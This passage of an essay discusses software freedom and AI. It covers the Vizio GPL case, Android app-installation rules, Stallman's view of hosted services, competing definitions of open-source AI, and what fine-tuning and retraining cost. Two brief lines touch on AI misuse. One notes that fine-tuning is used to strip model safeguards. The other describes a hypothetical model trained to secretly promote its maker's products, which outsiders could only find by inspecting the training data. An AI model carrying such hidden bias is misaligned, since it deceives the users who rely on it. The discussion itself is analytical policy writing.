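Torvalds celebrated the December ruling. He said that Vizio had been wrong to withhold its source code but had since corrected this, and he accused the Conservancy of trying to stretch the licence. The Conservancy denies that Vizio has corrected it. A month later, Kühn (2026) wrote in *Some Unfortunate Delays in our Struggle for Copyleft Justice* that the company still hadn't provided complete source code or the installation scripts.

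The trial was due to start in January 2026, but the court needed the time for an older case. Torque News' *TV Open Source Trial Could Shape Whether Car Owners Can Demand Dashboard* gave the new dates as 10 to 19 August. The Conservancy now lists the case as ongoing, with the trial in "late 2026".

If the Conservancy wins, buyers will have a right to the source code but may still own a television that won't run their changes. They may also be unable to trust the code they receive. heise online's *TV Software* raises the question of how the buyer of a locked device can check that the published code is the code inside it. An expert might compile the published code and compare the result with the television's own file, but only if that file can be copied off the device and the compiler reproduces it exactly.

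### Could manufacturers unlock devices safely?

Some manufacturers have found a compromise. Chromebooks have a developer mode that lets owners install their own software but turns off some features. According to a reader of Corbet's article, Sophos publishes the code, instructions and a special signing key for its Wi-Fi access points. The device does not accept that key until the owner connects a cable and changes a setting, and Sophos's own software then resets the device or warns that it is insecure. Requiring a cable prevents attackers from making the change over the internet, while still letting an owner make it with some effort.

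Another reader, who has worked on dangerous products, doesn't trust owners to test their changes as thoroughly as manufacturers do. She suggests dividing such products into a locked part that controls the hazards and an open part that anyone may change. Poor testing is a serious concern for an X-ray machine, where a mistake could injure a patient, but hardly one for a television.

Others in the same discussion think copyright is the wrong tool and would prefer a right-to-repair law. This objection is awkward for Stallman, who uses a similar argument against licences that forbid harmful uses. He can reply that version 3 restricts the company that sells the device and leaves the owner free to do anything with it. A repair law would still have the clear advantage that it could cover Linux televisions without the consent of thousands of programmers.

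### Installing apps on Android

Google is now tightening control over a different step, the installation of apps. In August 2025 it announced that certified Android devices, which include nearly all phones sold with Google's apps, would normally install only apps from developers who had registered with Google and proved their identity. This applies even to apps from outside Google's store. Google planned to start in September 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, and in 2027 elsewhere.

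Google says it wants to prevent fraud, and that it found over 50 times more malware in apps from the wider internet than in its own store. In a typical scam, a caller pretends to be from the victim's bank and frightens the victim into installing a "verification" app, which intercepts the bank's security codes. When Google blocks the app, the criminals publish another under a new name. Google expects this to be harder if the criminals have to prove an identity each time.

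After protests, Google promised to let experienced users bypass the rule. Under the process it described in March 2026, the phone's owner must turn on developer mode, confirm that nobody is coaching them, restart the phone and wait a day. Students and hobbyists can get a limited account without paying a fee or showing identity documents, but can share apps with at most 20 devices. Programmers can still install anything by connecting the phone to a computer.

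So a programmer who adds very large type to a free email app can use her version on her own phone much as before. To send it to her father in another town, she has to register with Google, or he has to go through the waiting period. The rule mostly affects the freedom to share changed versions. F-Droid, a store for free software apps, said it could not force its volunteer developers to register and that the original plan would end the project.

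The one-day wait seems a sensible defence against the telephone scam, which depends on rushing the victim. Registration is harder to justify, because criminals can use stolen identities and honest developers come to depend on Google's approval. Google's malware figure shows where the danger is, but not how much of it registration would prevent. FSF Europe argues, in a complaint carried by the Free Software Foundation's newsletter, that one or two big companies shouldn't decide whom a phone's owner may trust.

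### Why a free program on someone else's server isn't enough

A person who writes letters with a word processor on a company's website has even less control than the owner of a locked phone, because they have no copy of the program. The company can change the program at any time, and it receives the letters without needing spyware. Stallman's 2010 essay *Who Does That Server Really Serve?* compares this arrangement, which he calls service as a software substitute (SaaSS), to a proprietary program with spyware and a universal back door.

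A free licence on the word processor doesn't change this. Stallman told Hall that relying on someone else's server for your own computing "inherently subjugates you", even if the server runs a free program, because you can't modify that copy. Only the company has the four freedoms over it. You can't even patch the machine code, as a determined user sometimes can with a proprietary program on their own computer.

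The ordinary GPL gives users little control over software on remote servers, because its main condition applies when someone distributes copies. A company can improve a GPL word processor, run it on its servers for millions of people and keep the improvements secret. The FSF published the GNU Affero GPL in November 2007 to close this gap, building on a licence from a company called Affero. Anyone who changes a program under this licence and lets people use it over a network must offer them the source code of the changed version.

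This lets the letter writer set up the same word processor at home, or move to another host. But she still can't change the company's copy, check that the published code is what the server runs, or make the company delete her letters. Stallman recommends the Affero GPL for server programs but says it doesn't solve the problem of SaaSS. The licence mainly protects the exchange between developers, which is closer to Torvalds's reason for liking copyleft than to Stallman's.

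Stallman objects to an online service when it does your own computing, meaning work you could do by yourself with a copy of the right program. He calls this Service as a Software Substitute (SaaSS). Sending a message or buying a book isn't SaaSS, because it involves somebody else and so the computing isn't yours alone. Web search isn't either, because you are looking through a collection that the search company assembled. But using the company's server to search your own website is SaaSS.

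The distinction makes sense, but it doesn't reflect how much power a company has. A search engine can record what people worry about and determine which newspapers they see, which may well matter more than control over their word processor. The four freedoms don't cover this, so the movement has to criticise it as surveillance or manipulation.

### Is a hosted language model SaaSS?

Most people use language models that run on the developers' servers. Stallman calls all such models SaaSS, which he says is always unjust. The label clearly fits when someone asks a model to shorten a letter, because a copy on her own computer could do the same job. It fits less obviously when she asks who won a medieval battle, since that looks more like consulting someone else's collection of information.

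In a 2023 exchange about Emacs, someone asked whether models are "just data" or more like a program. Stallman replied that the question probably wasn't crucial, because models are part of what controls the system's behaviour and so should be free. That seems right about the need for a free licence, but the distinction matters more for SaaSS. If the weights are a program, both requests are the user's own computing, but if they are a collection of facts, the question about the battle resembles a web search. The best argument for Stallman's view is that a user who has the weights can make both requests at home without anyone's help, whereas she can't keep a current copy of the whole web.

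A contributor to an Emacs mailing list objected that Stallman treats two different situations alike. Some people use a hosted model because its owner won't let them have a copy, while others use a hosted model with a free licence because their own computer isn't powerful enough. The second group could buy the hardware and run the same model, so the contributor thought they were merely renting a service. Another contributor compared this to letting people use Emacs without compiling it themselves. On this view, the important thing is that users could do it themselves, even if they don't.

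The value of this possibility depends on the price of the hardware. Many published models use 16 bits of memory for each weight, but people often round the weights to 4 bits, with some loss of quality. A billion weights then need about half a gigabyte (GB), plus some room for the conversation.

| Open-weight model | Weights | Memory at 4 bits | Hardware that can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b (OpenAI, 2025) | 21 billion | About 11 GB | A good laptop with 16 GB |
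| gpt-oss-120b (OpenAI, 2025) | 117 billion | About 59 GB | Nvidia's 128 GB desktop machine, $3,999 at its 2025 launch |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai, 2026) | 744 billion | About 372 GB | Apple's 512 GB Mac Studio, about $9,500 at its 2025 launch |
| Kimi K2 (Moonshot AI, 2025) | 1 trillion | About 500 GB | A server with eight data-centre chips, typically over $200,000 |

The Mac Studio would also be fast enough for one person. GLM-5 uses about 40 billion of its weights for each token (a word or piece of a word), so the computer must read about 20 GB from memory each time. It can read 819 GB a second, so it can produce at most about 40 tokens a second. That is faster than most people read, though the real speed would be lower.

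Renting is still much cheaper for ordinary use. Spread over four years, a $9,500 home machine costs about $6.50 a day before electricity. If a host charges $3 per million tokens of output, someone who receives 50,000 tokens a day pays 15 cents a day. The home machine would have to generate text at full speed for about 15 hours a day to match the host's price. The host can charge so little because its machines are rarely idle and each reading of the weights serves many customers.

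Anyone is free to run a leading open model at home, but in practice few besides businesses and wealthy enthusiasts can. Many people can run the smaller models, and as one Emacs contributor pointed out, a handheld device can connect to a more powerful computer that its owner keeps at home.

Stallman's rules allow another solution. In his essay on servers, he says that renting a computer isn't service as a software substitute (SaaSS) if the user chooses and installs the software, because the rented machine is then effectively hers. She could therefore rent eight suitable chips for very roughly $20 to $30 an hour at 2025 prices and run a free model on them without breaking his rules. Paying a company to run the same model for her would break them, because the company could swap in a cheaper version, change the hidden instructions or keep her questions.

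The Emacs contributors are right that a customer who rents an open-weight model is better off than someone who uses a closed one, as the customers who lost Fable 5 found out. She can move to another host, which gives hosts a reason to behave well. But while she stays, she has no more control over the copy she uses than customers of any other remote service have over theirs.

Other free software organisations are more willing to compromise. In its *Recommendations When Using LLM-backed Generative AI Systems for FOSS Contributions*, Software Freedom Conservancy says it detests proprietary tools but accepts AI coding assistants as a "strategic compromise" when they greatly speed up work on free software, though nobody should have to use them. Stallman once accepted proprietary Unix for a similar reason. Even the GNU Project is less strict about its programs than Stallman is about his own computing.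 In the 2023 exchange, he recalled no rule against Emacs features that connect to servers whose code is secret.

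## What must be released for an AI model to be free?

Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own machine controls that copy. But the freedom to study and change a program requires its source code, and people disagree about what a model's source code is. The GPL defines source code as the preferred form of a work for making changes to it. For a model, that could be the weights, because people often change a model by training it further. It could also be the training data and the code that turned the data into weights.

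Suppose a clinic uses a model to turn doctors' dictation into text, and the model makes many mistakes with Glaswegian accents. If the clinic has the weights, it can record its own Glaswegian doctors and fine-tune the model on the recordings. If it also has the training data and code, it can find out whether, for example, the developer had few Scottish recordings or a filter removed them as noise. The clinic could then fix the data and retrain the model, if it could afford to.

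The FSF, the Software Freedom Conservancy and the OSI all published answers in October 2024, within about a week of each other. The FSF and the Conservancy want the training data to be free as well, while the OSI accepts a detailed description of any data the developer can't share.

### Is fine-tuning enough?

Debian's volunteers argued about this in the spring of 2025, because their main archive accepts only free software. One of them, Aigars Mahinovs, argued that a model's weights are useful without the original training data. A company that wants to adapt a language model to its business can train the finished weights on its own documents. In his view, even a developer on a desert island would be better off with the weights than with nothing.

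Most people would also prefer to fine-tune an existing model because training one from scratch costs far more. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight for each token, so a model with 7 billion weights and 2 trillion tokens of training data needs about 6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² operations. A data-centre chip that performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second would need about 58,000 hours, which costs $175,000 at $3 an hour. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens would take the chip less than 20 minutes and cost under a dollar.

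Russ Allbery, another Debian developer, wasn't persuaded. Allbery (2025) compared fine-tuning to using a library, a collection of code that other programs call on. Programmers use the standard C library constantly and rarely want to change it, but Debian wouldn't ship it without source code, because sometimes somebody does need to change it. Allbery replied to the desert island argument that people there would be better off with almost any useful proprietary program than with nothing. Allbery also found it suspiciously convenient to conclude that weights are enough, given how hard it is to treat training data as source code.

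The library comparison isn't exact, because fine-tuning changes the weights, while a program that calls a library leaves the library unchanged. Some changes also require the training data. Nobody can use the weights alone to find out how the model would have turned out if the data had been filtered differently, or to rebuild it without one newspaper's articles. People therefore prefer the weights for some changes and the data for others, so the GPL's test, which asks for the preferred form for making modifications, doesn't settle which of the two counts as source code.

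Sam Hartman (2025), in *Non-LLM example where we do not in practice use original training data*, described the spam filters that many Debian developers run on their own mail. Whenever someone marks a message as spam, the filter adjusts its weights, and Hartman doesn't keep all the messages. He thought anyone who published such a filter should also release whatever training messages they still had, plus any scripts. But Ansgar, a fellow developer, pointed out that the messages would need a free licence too, and neither spammers nor ordinary correspondents attach one.

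Hartman's rule would put users on an equal footing with the author. In the comment *Back to basics*, pabs (2025) argues that the free software movement has always aimed at this kind of equality, and that it is impossible without the training data. Allbery goes further, writing that the data should be available even if the developer never kept it. There is a good reason for this requirement, though it seems harsh in the case of Hartman's spam filter. If developers owed users only what they still had, a company could satisfy the rule by deleting its data on the day of release.

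A more basic problem with the "preferred form" test is that it concerns only changing a program, while freedom 1 also covers studying it. For ordinary software this makes no difference, because programmers read and edit the same files. A model's weights are good enough for many changes but almost useless to read. The Open Source Initiative's *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* concedes that training data is important for studying a model, and argues only that practitioners don't necessarily use it to modify one. Even if that is right, users without the training data lack material they need to study the model.

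### What outsiders can learn only from the data

Allbery gives the example of a company that trains a model to praise its own products, or those of anyone who paid, and then releases it as a free model. Free software rules have always let a developer put advertising in a program, as long as everyone else may take it out. People who have the training data can at least search it for the planted material and, if the model is small, retrain without it. If they have only the weights, they have to work backwards from the model's behaviour, which is much harder.

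In an October 2024 statement, quoted in FOSS Force's *Is AI Compatible With Free Software?* (2025), the FSF said it couldn't call a machine-learning application free unless users had the four freedoms over all the training data and the scripts that process it. Zoë Kooyman and Krzysztof Siewicz of the FSF explained the position at FOSDEM in February 2025, saying that users must be able to retrain a model from scratch, not just train it further. The FSF's main example is bias, which as far as they knew can't be trained out of a finished model.

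They weren't sure about this and listed it among their open questions later in the same talk. Fine-tuning can change how a model behaves, and people already use it to remove safeguards. But people have to notice a bias before they can train against it. The clinic will soon hear complaints about Glaswegian accents, whereas a model that sorts job applications might mark down graduates of certain colleges for years before anyone compares the results. The case for having the data is therefore stronger for finding a bias than for removing it.

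The FSF argues for releasing training data from its first principle, that users should get everything they need to control their computing. It doesn't claim that the data is source code. *Free Software Foundation's criteria for free machine learning applications*, a set of slides by Kooyman and Siewicz, states that the parts of a model that aren't software have no equivalent of source code. Arguing from user control seems better, because it doesn't depend on what AI developers prefer to work with when they make changes.

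Memorised text is another reason to want the training data. Language models sometimes repeat passages of their training data word for word, and a programmer who accepts such a passage from an AI assistant may be copying somebody's code without the notices its licence requires. Software Freedom Conservancy's *SFC Announces Aspirational Statement on LLM-backed generative AI for Programming* (2024) describes an ideal assistant that would alert the programmer when this happens and add the right notices. A tool can do that reliably only if someone has the training data to compare with the model's output.

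The Conservancy's slogan for the ideal system is "FOSS in, FOSS out, and FOSS throughout", where FOSS stands for free and open source software. The weights, settings, training data and all the code would be under free licences, and the training data would also be fully identified and available to everyone on the internet. The Conservancy calls this an aspiration, not a definition. It had watched earlier debates turn into what it calls a race to the bottom, in which activists write down the least they will accept and companies do exactly that much.

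In the ideal, people would use the system only to write free software, never proprietary software. A licence term requiring this would restrict use, so the system would fail freedom 0. The statement doesn't explain how else anyone would ensure it.

The FSF told its FOSDEM audience that it had no deadline for final criteria but that the work wouldn't take years. Almost two years later, it doesn't seem to have published any. It came closest in its April 2026 criticism of RAIL licences, quoted by Slashdot, where it included the trained model and the complete training inputs among the things users need in order to control their computing. Stallman applies the same standard.

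### Data that nobody may publish

The OSI worked from the "preferred form" test. It published version 1.0 of its Open Source AI Definition (OSAID) on 28 October 2024. Under the Open Source Initiative's definition, the preferred form for changing a machine-learning system has three parts:

- **Parameters.** The developer must release the weights on terms the OSI approves.
- **Code.** This means everything used to train and run the system, including the programs that filtered the data and the settings for the training run.
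- **Data information.** The developer must describe the data in enough detail that "a skilled person can build a substantially equivalent system". The description has to cover where all the data came from, how the developer chose and labelled it, and where others can get whatever is public or for sale.

The filtering code matters because developers don't train on raw web pages. They first remove duplicates, advertisements and much else. *Free/Open Source Software in the Era of AI Hype* (2025), a lecture given in Paris, lists the training data as something that goes through several stages of processing. In the clinic's case, the filtering code might be enough to show that the developer had removed Scottish speech.

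The OSI doesn't demand all the data, mainly because people can often legally train on data they can't legally republish. It sorts data into four classes. Developers may copy and share *open* data. Anyone can look at *public* data for as long as it stays online. People can get *obtainable* data, though perhaps for a fee. *Unshareable* data, such as patients' records, has to stay private. Developers may use all four in an open-source model. The FAQ adds that they must share the open data, although the definition asks only for a list of public data and where to find it. The difference matters because, as the OSI admits, links stop working.

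Allbery's example of a cat detector shows how much the two sides disagree. Allbery thinks that training a model on other people's photographs to recognise cats is probably lawful and does the photographers no harm. But nobody could release the labelled photographs under a free licence without the photographers' consent, so Allbery would call the detector proprietary. Under the OSI's rule, it could be open source if its developer published the weights and code and described the photographs properly.

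Someone at FOSDEM raised a much harder case. A program that detects images of child abuse has to learn from such images, which nobody should publish. The FSF's speakers replied that they would still call such a system nonfree, but that using a nonfree system might sometimes be morally justified. The October 2024 statement had already suggested this for models trained on medical records. It called using such models "ethically excusable" if they do a specialised job vital to society, their software is free, and users can train them further or retrain them from scratch.

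A reply on the OSI's forum, in *FSF announced basics of free ML Application definition*, cited this as evidence that the two organisations are very close. They agree that a hospital may use a diagnostic model trained on patient records that stay private. But the FSF treats this as an exception for work of great social value, whereas the OSI would approve a chatbot trained on unshareable data as fully as any other open-source system. The FSF fears that if it offers developers an easy exemption, they will stop looking for methods that don't need private data.

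The security expert Bruce Schneier, quoted by FOSS Force, called the OSI's definition "terrible" because it allows secret training data, which he regards as the model's source code. Perens also regards the data as source code and would apply the original Open Source Definition to it. "Secret" is a little unfair, since developers have to describe the data and publish the code that processed it. But outsiders can't check the description against the data, so they have to trust the developer about the data they wanted to study.

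A "skilled person" also needs access to data. The OSI wants its data information to let a hospital build a dataset of the same structure from its own patients. A large hospital could do that, but a charity that suspects the model misses heart attacks in women has no patient records, so it couldn't build the dataset however skilled its staff are. An All Things Open article compares the OSI's approach to the GPL's definition of source code, but the GPL requires developers to provide the source itself. A description wouldn't satisfy it, even one detailed enough for a good programmer to write equivalent code.

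### Would any useful model qualify?

The OSI also argues that a rule requiring all the data would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. In Debian's debate, people who wanted the strict rule anyway gave some support to this claim.

In *Interpretation of DFSG on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Models*, Mo Zhou (2025) proposed that Debian keep models out of its main archive if they have a free licence but come without their original training data or training program. (DFSG stands for the Debian Free Software Guidelines.) Zhou left open whether Debian's separate section for nonfree programs could carry them. Debian's *General Resolution* (2025) lists eight developers who seconded the proposal. A stricter rival text, *Counter-Proposal -- Interpretation of DFSG on (AI) Models* (2025), would have required developers to obtain every work in the training data legally and honour all the licences.

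In an appendix to Debian's proposal, Zhou acknowledges that almost no existing model good enough to be useful could enter the main archive. Zhou also describes a paradox in which volunteers are defining something they can't yet make. In the 1980s, one programmer could write Emacs and then call it free software, but volunteers can't easily train a large model.

Debian never voted on the question. Zhou withdrew the proposal on 8 May 2025, explaining that the community wasn't ready and that a vote without well-prepared alternatives would convince fewer people. Debian's vote on AI in August 2026 was about contributions written with AI.

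The Conservancy answers the paradox by arguing that nearly every proposal in the history of free software looked unrealistic until somebody carried it out. GNU is a good example, but each small program its volunteers wrote was useful as soon as it worked. Although volunteers can collect and clean data in the same piecemeal way, somebody still has to pay for the training run, and a model is of no use until much of that money has been spent.

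The size of the training data is another obstacle for large language models. In the talk *why you cannot apt install an llm yet*, Pappacoda (2025), one of the developers who had seconded Zhou's proposal, notes that the original dataset for GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, was 40 gigabytes, while Debian's largest package is 1 gigabyte. Current models learn from far more data. At about four bytes per token, 15 trillion tokens take up 60 terabytes, or 60,000 times the size of that package. But TinyStories, a dataset of simple children's stories, takes up only about 2 gigabytes, and the llm.c project has retrained the smallest version of GPT-2 in well under two hours. At FOSDEM, Kooyman and Siewicz similarly warned against lowering the standard for all of machine learning because of the difficulties with one kind of model. A strict rule is practical for a small speech recogniser or spelling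 checker trained on freely licensed data.

The OSI's rule is also demanding. When volunteers tested it, five models passed, including OLMo and Pythia, both from nonprofit laboratories, but all sixteen releases in Mozilla's survey fell short on data information. The leading open-weight developers are apparently as unwilling to describe their data in detail as they are to publish it. They may fear lawsuits from authors, or may not want to help their competitors. The OSI compromised a good deal so that useful models could qualify, but so far very few have.

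### One label or several?

A loose definition carries the opposite risk, that companies will give their models a label the models don't deserve. Meta did this with Llama, despite the restrictions in its licence. The FSF's speakers call this "freewashing". The OSI's definition excludes such models, along with any released only as weights. Its critics worry more about companies that fully meet the definition without releasing their datasets. The forum post that started the OSI thread argues that collecting and curating data is most of the work on many models. Outsiders can't contribute to that work if they can't see the dataset, even though the movement has always promoted collaboration.

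One solution is to give weights-only releases a name of their own. The Open Weight Definition, which FOSS Force reprints, replaces "source code" with "weights" in the old Open Source Definition. Anyone may use, change and sell the weights for any purpose, but the developer needn't release any data or training code. The definition is hard to misuse because it requires little, and a customer who reads "open weight" knows that the data may be secret.

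Mozilla would go further and drop the single label. Its *A New Approach to Open Source AI*, published in August 2026, summarises a framework that grew out of a 2024 meeting of more than 40 researchers, developers and policy experts. The framework treats openness as a gradient and assesses each component separately, so a model can be described as having open weights, closed data and half-finished documentation. Under this framework, safety depends on the system around the model as well as on the weights. Mozilla deliberately doesn't name a correct level of openness and leaves developers and regulators to weigh each case.

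This is surely the most informative way to describe a model. The clinic could see at a glance that it may fine-tune the speech recogniser but can't inspect the recordings. But people also need a standard for what to accept. Debian has to put a package in its main archive or leave it out, and a volunteer writing a model has to know what to aim for. The FSF insists on two categories for this reason. Its speakers said that once you start calling something "almost free", you erode the possibility of full freedom.

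### What the word is worth in European law

The European Union's AI Act also requires a yes-or-no answer, because it exempts free and open-source models from some duties. Companies that supply general-purpose models must normally write technical documentation for regulators and for the firms that build on their models, and companies outside the EU must appoint a representative there. These duties do not apply if the model has a free and open-source licence and its developer publishes the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model.

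The developer doesn't have to publish the training data. The Act's preamble says that releasing a model as open source doesn't necessarily reveal much about its data. For that reason, even exempt developers must have a policy for complying with copyright law and must publish a summary of what they trained the model on. The summary is much less detailed than the information about training data that the OSI asks for.

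The exemption doesn't cover the most powerful models, which the Act describes as having systemic risk. The Act presumes this risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations. By the six-operations rule, a model that uses 40 billion weights for each token, as GLM-5 does, would reach this level after about 42 trillion tokens of training, so some very large open-weight models can still qualify for the exemption.

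In July 2025 the European Commission published guidelines on how it interprets these terms. The licence must let people use, change and distribute the model without paying. A model doesn't qualify if its licence limits it to research or non-commercial use, or requires separate permission above a certain number of users, as Llama's does. But the Commission allows proportionate restrictions on uses that would seriously endanger public safety or fundamental rights, though neither the FSF nor the OSI would accept such restrictions.

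| | Weights | Code | Training data | Use restrictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSF (no final criteria yet) | Free | All free | All free | Not allowed |
| Conservancy's ideal for programming assistants | Free | All free | All public and free | For writing free software only |
| Debian proposal (withdrawn) | Free licence | Training program required | Original data required | Not allowed |
| OSI's definition (OSAID 1.0) | On approved terms | All code for training and running | Detailed description, with sources | Not allowed |
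| Open Weight Definition | Free to use, change and sell | Not required | Not required | Not allowed |
| Mozilla's framework | Described | Described | Described | No fixed rule |
| EU exemption, as the Commission reads it | Public | Architecture and usage information only | Summary | Proportionate safety limits allowed |

So the law applies the movement's term "free and open-source" to something close to an open-weight release. This gives companies a legal reason to publish weights, which helps users run and fine-tune models themselves, but hardly any reason to publish the training data.

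The Act also differs from the free software movement, whose four freedoms allow people to sell copies, because a developer who charges for a model generally loses the exemption. A company that sold copies of a model with all its data and code could therefore have to provide regulators with more paperwork than one that gave away the weights and kept everything else secret.

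## What can users do with the models now released?

Users have to work with what developers have published, whether or not it meets the definitions. Suppose a housing charity in Belfast uses a language model to draft answers to tenants, and the model keeps quoting English law, which differs from Northern Ireland's. The charity wants to find out why, correct the model, and share the corrected version with other charities.

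A user might be using Claude Fable, which Anthropic's customers can reach only over the internet; GLM-5.3, whose weights Z.ai published in August 2026; or Olmo 3, a fully open model from Ai2, a nonprofit laboratory in Seattle. Interconnects' *Olmo 3* lists what Ai2 released: two sizes of the model (7 billion and 32 billion weights), the training data, the code, the training logs, and checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved at intervals during training.

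### Three models and four freedoms

| | Claude Fable | GLM-5.3 | Olmo 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freedom 0: run it for any purpose | Only for purposes Anthropic allows, while it offers the model | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom 1: study it | Only by asking it questions | Weights and behaviour, but not the training | Weights, data, code and logs |
| Freedom 1: change it | Only the instructions it receives | Fine-tune it, but not rebuild it from other data | Fine-tune it or retrain it |
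| Freedom 2: share copies | No | Yes | Yes |
| Freedom 3: share changed versions | No | Yes, without the original data | Yes, with the data |
| What is missing | Weights, data and code | Data and much of the training code | Free licences for text that other people wrote |

The charity can't run, share or alter Claude Fable itself because it has no copy of the model. It can tell the model to use Northern Irish law and paste in the relevant statute, which may well solve the practical problem. Some companies also fine-tune hosted models for customers, but they keep the fine-tuned models on their own servers. The charity could send its instructions to other charities, but each would need its own account with Anthropic.

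GLM-5.3's MIT licence lets the charity use the model for anything and give it to anyone, as long as the copyright notice stays attached. The charity can also fine-tune the weights on its own advice letters. But it can't find out whether Z.ai's training data contained any Northern Irish statutes. In *Olmo 3 and the Open LLM Renaissance*, Wolfe calls published weights "only a shallow snapshot" of the training process. Paris and colleagues go further and argue that weights and code without the data and documentation don't give people the freedoms to use, study, change and share a system. Their argument is right about studying a model but too strong about the other freedoms, since the charity can run GLM-5.3 and pass it on.

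Developers often use freedom 3. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI* (2026), a Chinese news report, counts more than 170,000 models built on Alibaba's Qwen. Even large American companies do this. According to 华尔街见闻's *过去7个月，美国开源模型向中国“抄作业”* (2026), most of the American open models with over 100 billion weights released between January and July 2026 were adapted or converted from Chinese ones.

OpenUK's *The Commons we have not yet created* (2026) objects that "there is no GPL for weights", and that a company can withdraw a weights-only release tomorrow. The first point is largely true in practice, because the usual licences are permissive, so anyone may fine-tune GLM-5.3 and keep the result secret. The second is exaggerated, because the charity would keep its copy and its permission to use it even if Z.ai took the files off its page. But the charity would not get the next version, and without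 the training data nobody else could rebuild the model from scratch to continue Z.ai's work.

Olmo 3 comes closest to offering all four freedoms. VentureBeat's *Ai2's Olmo 3 family challenges Qwen and Llama with efficient open reasoning* reports that the model has a permissive licence, Apache 2.0, and InfoQ (2025) reports that the datasets have permissive licences too. But much of the text comes from web pages that other people wrote, and Ai2 can license only its collection, not the pages themselves. Olmo 3 would therefore not meet the Conservancy's ideal, which requires free licences for all the data. The FSF hasn't finished its criteria, so it's unclear whether Olmo 3 would meet them.

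Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, built the model Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS). When CSCS (2026) announced version 1.5 on 24 July, it said that people could inspect the model's training data, code and development process. For the original release, the project published scripts that rebuild the training data from public sources, rather than the finished data files, according to the blog post *Apertus why fully open matters more* (2026). This spares the project from republishing other people's text, but users can rebuild the data only while those sources stay online.

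Stallman told Hall that since January 2026 he had heard of a language model that seemed to be free, including its training inputs. He didn't name it, and he could have meant either of these models. Apertus is a reasonable guess because version 1.5 came out in July, but he may have meant Olmo 3, which came out in November 2025, and heard of it late.

Users who want the extra freedom have to accept a weaker model. Olmo 3's larger version has 32 billion weights, while GLM-5, the first of the line that led to GLM-5.3, has 744 billion. Interconnects, whose author worked on Olmo, calls it the best fully open model of its size but says that "these aren't huge models". The charity may not need a huge model to answer tenants' letters, but a company that wants an AI agent to do a day's programming probably does, and it will have to give up access to the training data to get one.

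### How common is each kind of release?

Hugging Face now hosts more than 3 million public models, but few are widely used. 华尔街见闻 reports that by the summer of 2026, 85.6 per cent had been downloaded fewer than 200 times, while 1.5 per cent accounted for 99.2 per cent of all downloads. The licences of that 1.5 per cent, about 45,000 models, therefore affect far more people than those of the rest.

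gabtos, in *Open Source AI Discovery*, a survey made with the OSI and presented in October 2025, counted licences in two ways. The first was to search Hugging Face for models with the word "open" in their names or descriptions. This found 20,069 models. About 28 per cent had one of the two commonest open-source licences, Apache 2.0 and MIT, but 58 per cent had no known licence. That is a bad result for users, because a developer who advertises openness and attaches no licence may not have given anyone permission to do anything.

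The second search collected 2,028 models from large developers such as Google, Microsoft and Alibaba. By the survey's counts, 1,246 of them, or 61 per cent, had an Apache or MIT licence. But the developers tended to choose those licences for smaller or older models and to restrict their best ones. One DeepSeek licence prohibited military use, for example, and xAI's licence for Grok 2 prohibited using the model's output to train other AI models.

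Chinese developers, at least, seem to have loosened their licences since then. 钛媒体's *全球开源AI大洗牌，中国开源模型加速崛起* (2026) reports that over 80 per cent of Chinese models with more than 20 billion weights have fairly permissive licences. But according to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, only half of the ten most-used models in Mozilla's report have an OSI-approved licence.

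Fully open models are much rarer. In *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, Lambert (2026) gives Ai2, EleutherAI, Hugging Face and Marin as examples of groups that release weights, data and code. The Apertus team does too. Nvidia comes close with its Nemotron models, publishing much but not all of the data. There are surely others, but few compared with the roughly 1,500 leading open models that Lambert and Brand (2026) track. Few models pass the OSI's definition, and serendeep tells developers in *The Open Source AI Lie*, "You've almost certainly never shipped any of them to production."

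### What does it cost to change a model?

The charity has 2,000 old advice letters of about 500 words each, which come to roughly 1.3 million tokens. If it runs them through Olmo 3 three times, it will train on about 4 million tokens. Training the model again from scratch would take about 6 trillion. At six operations per weight for each token, and with the same chip and price as before ($3 an hour), the costs are:

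| Job | Tokens | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune Olmo 3 (32 billion weights) on the letters | 4 million | About half an hour | $1.60 |
| Retrain Olmo 3 (32 billion) | 6 trillion | 800,000 | $2.4 million |
| Retrain the first Apertus (8 billion) | 15 trillion | 500,000 | $1.5 million |
| Retrain the first Apertus (70 billion) | 15 trillion | 4.4 million | $13 million |

The figures for Apertus use the model sizes and token count in *Swiss universities unveil fully open source AI model*. All of these figures are minimum costs for a training run that goes perfectly. They leave out failed attempts, data preparation, later rounds of training and the salaries of skilled staff.

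Memory can be a bigger obstacle to fine-tuning than computing time. A program that adjusts every weight typically stores about 16 bytes for each one, which hold the weight itself, the latest correction to it and running averages of earlier corrections. Olmo 3 would need about 512 gigabytes, or seven chips with 80 gigabytes each. GLM-5 would need about 12 terabytes, or 150 such chips.

Most people avoid this by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small addition. Much of a model consists of large grids of weights, and a grid of 5,000 by 5,000 contains 25 million numbers. The addition might be two smaller grids, one 5,000 by 16 and the other 16 by 5,000, which together contain only 160,000 numbers. Multiplying them produces a full-sized grid of corrections. The program has to keep the extra information for fewer than 1 per cent as many numbers, and it can round the original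 weights to save more space. A single good graphics card is then enough to fine-tune Olmo 3. GLM-5 still needs a server with eight data-centre chips, but the charity could rent one for about $24 an hour.

Users can exercise freedom 1 cheaply by fine-tuning a model, but rebuilding one costs far more than most of them can afford. Fully open models offer a compromise, because users can resume training from a late checkpoint. If the charity returned to a point 95 per cent of the way through Olmo 3's training and added Northern Irish law to the remaining data, the run would cost about $120,000. One charity couldn't afford that, but a group of charities with a government grant might be able to.

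Even fine-tuning requires skills that many users lack. In Mozilla's survey of 1,411 developers, 27 per cent named the cost of computing as a difficulty with open models and 18 per cent named fine-tuning or customising them. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods*, a United Nations University report by Stinckwich, Wong and colleagues (2026), similarly argues that an openly licensed AI system can still be out of reach for poorer countries, because other people have the data, computers and experts. When the report was written, no AI system had been formally recognised as a digital public good, a label for open technology that serves development.

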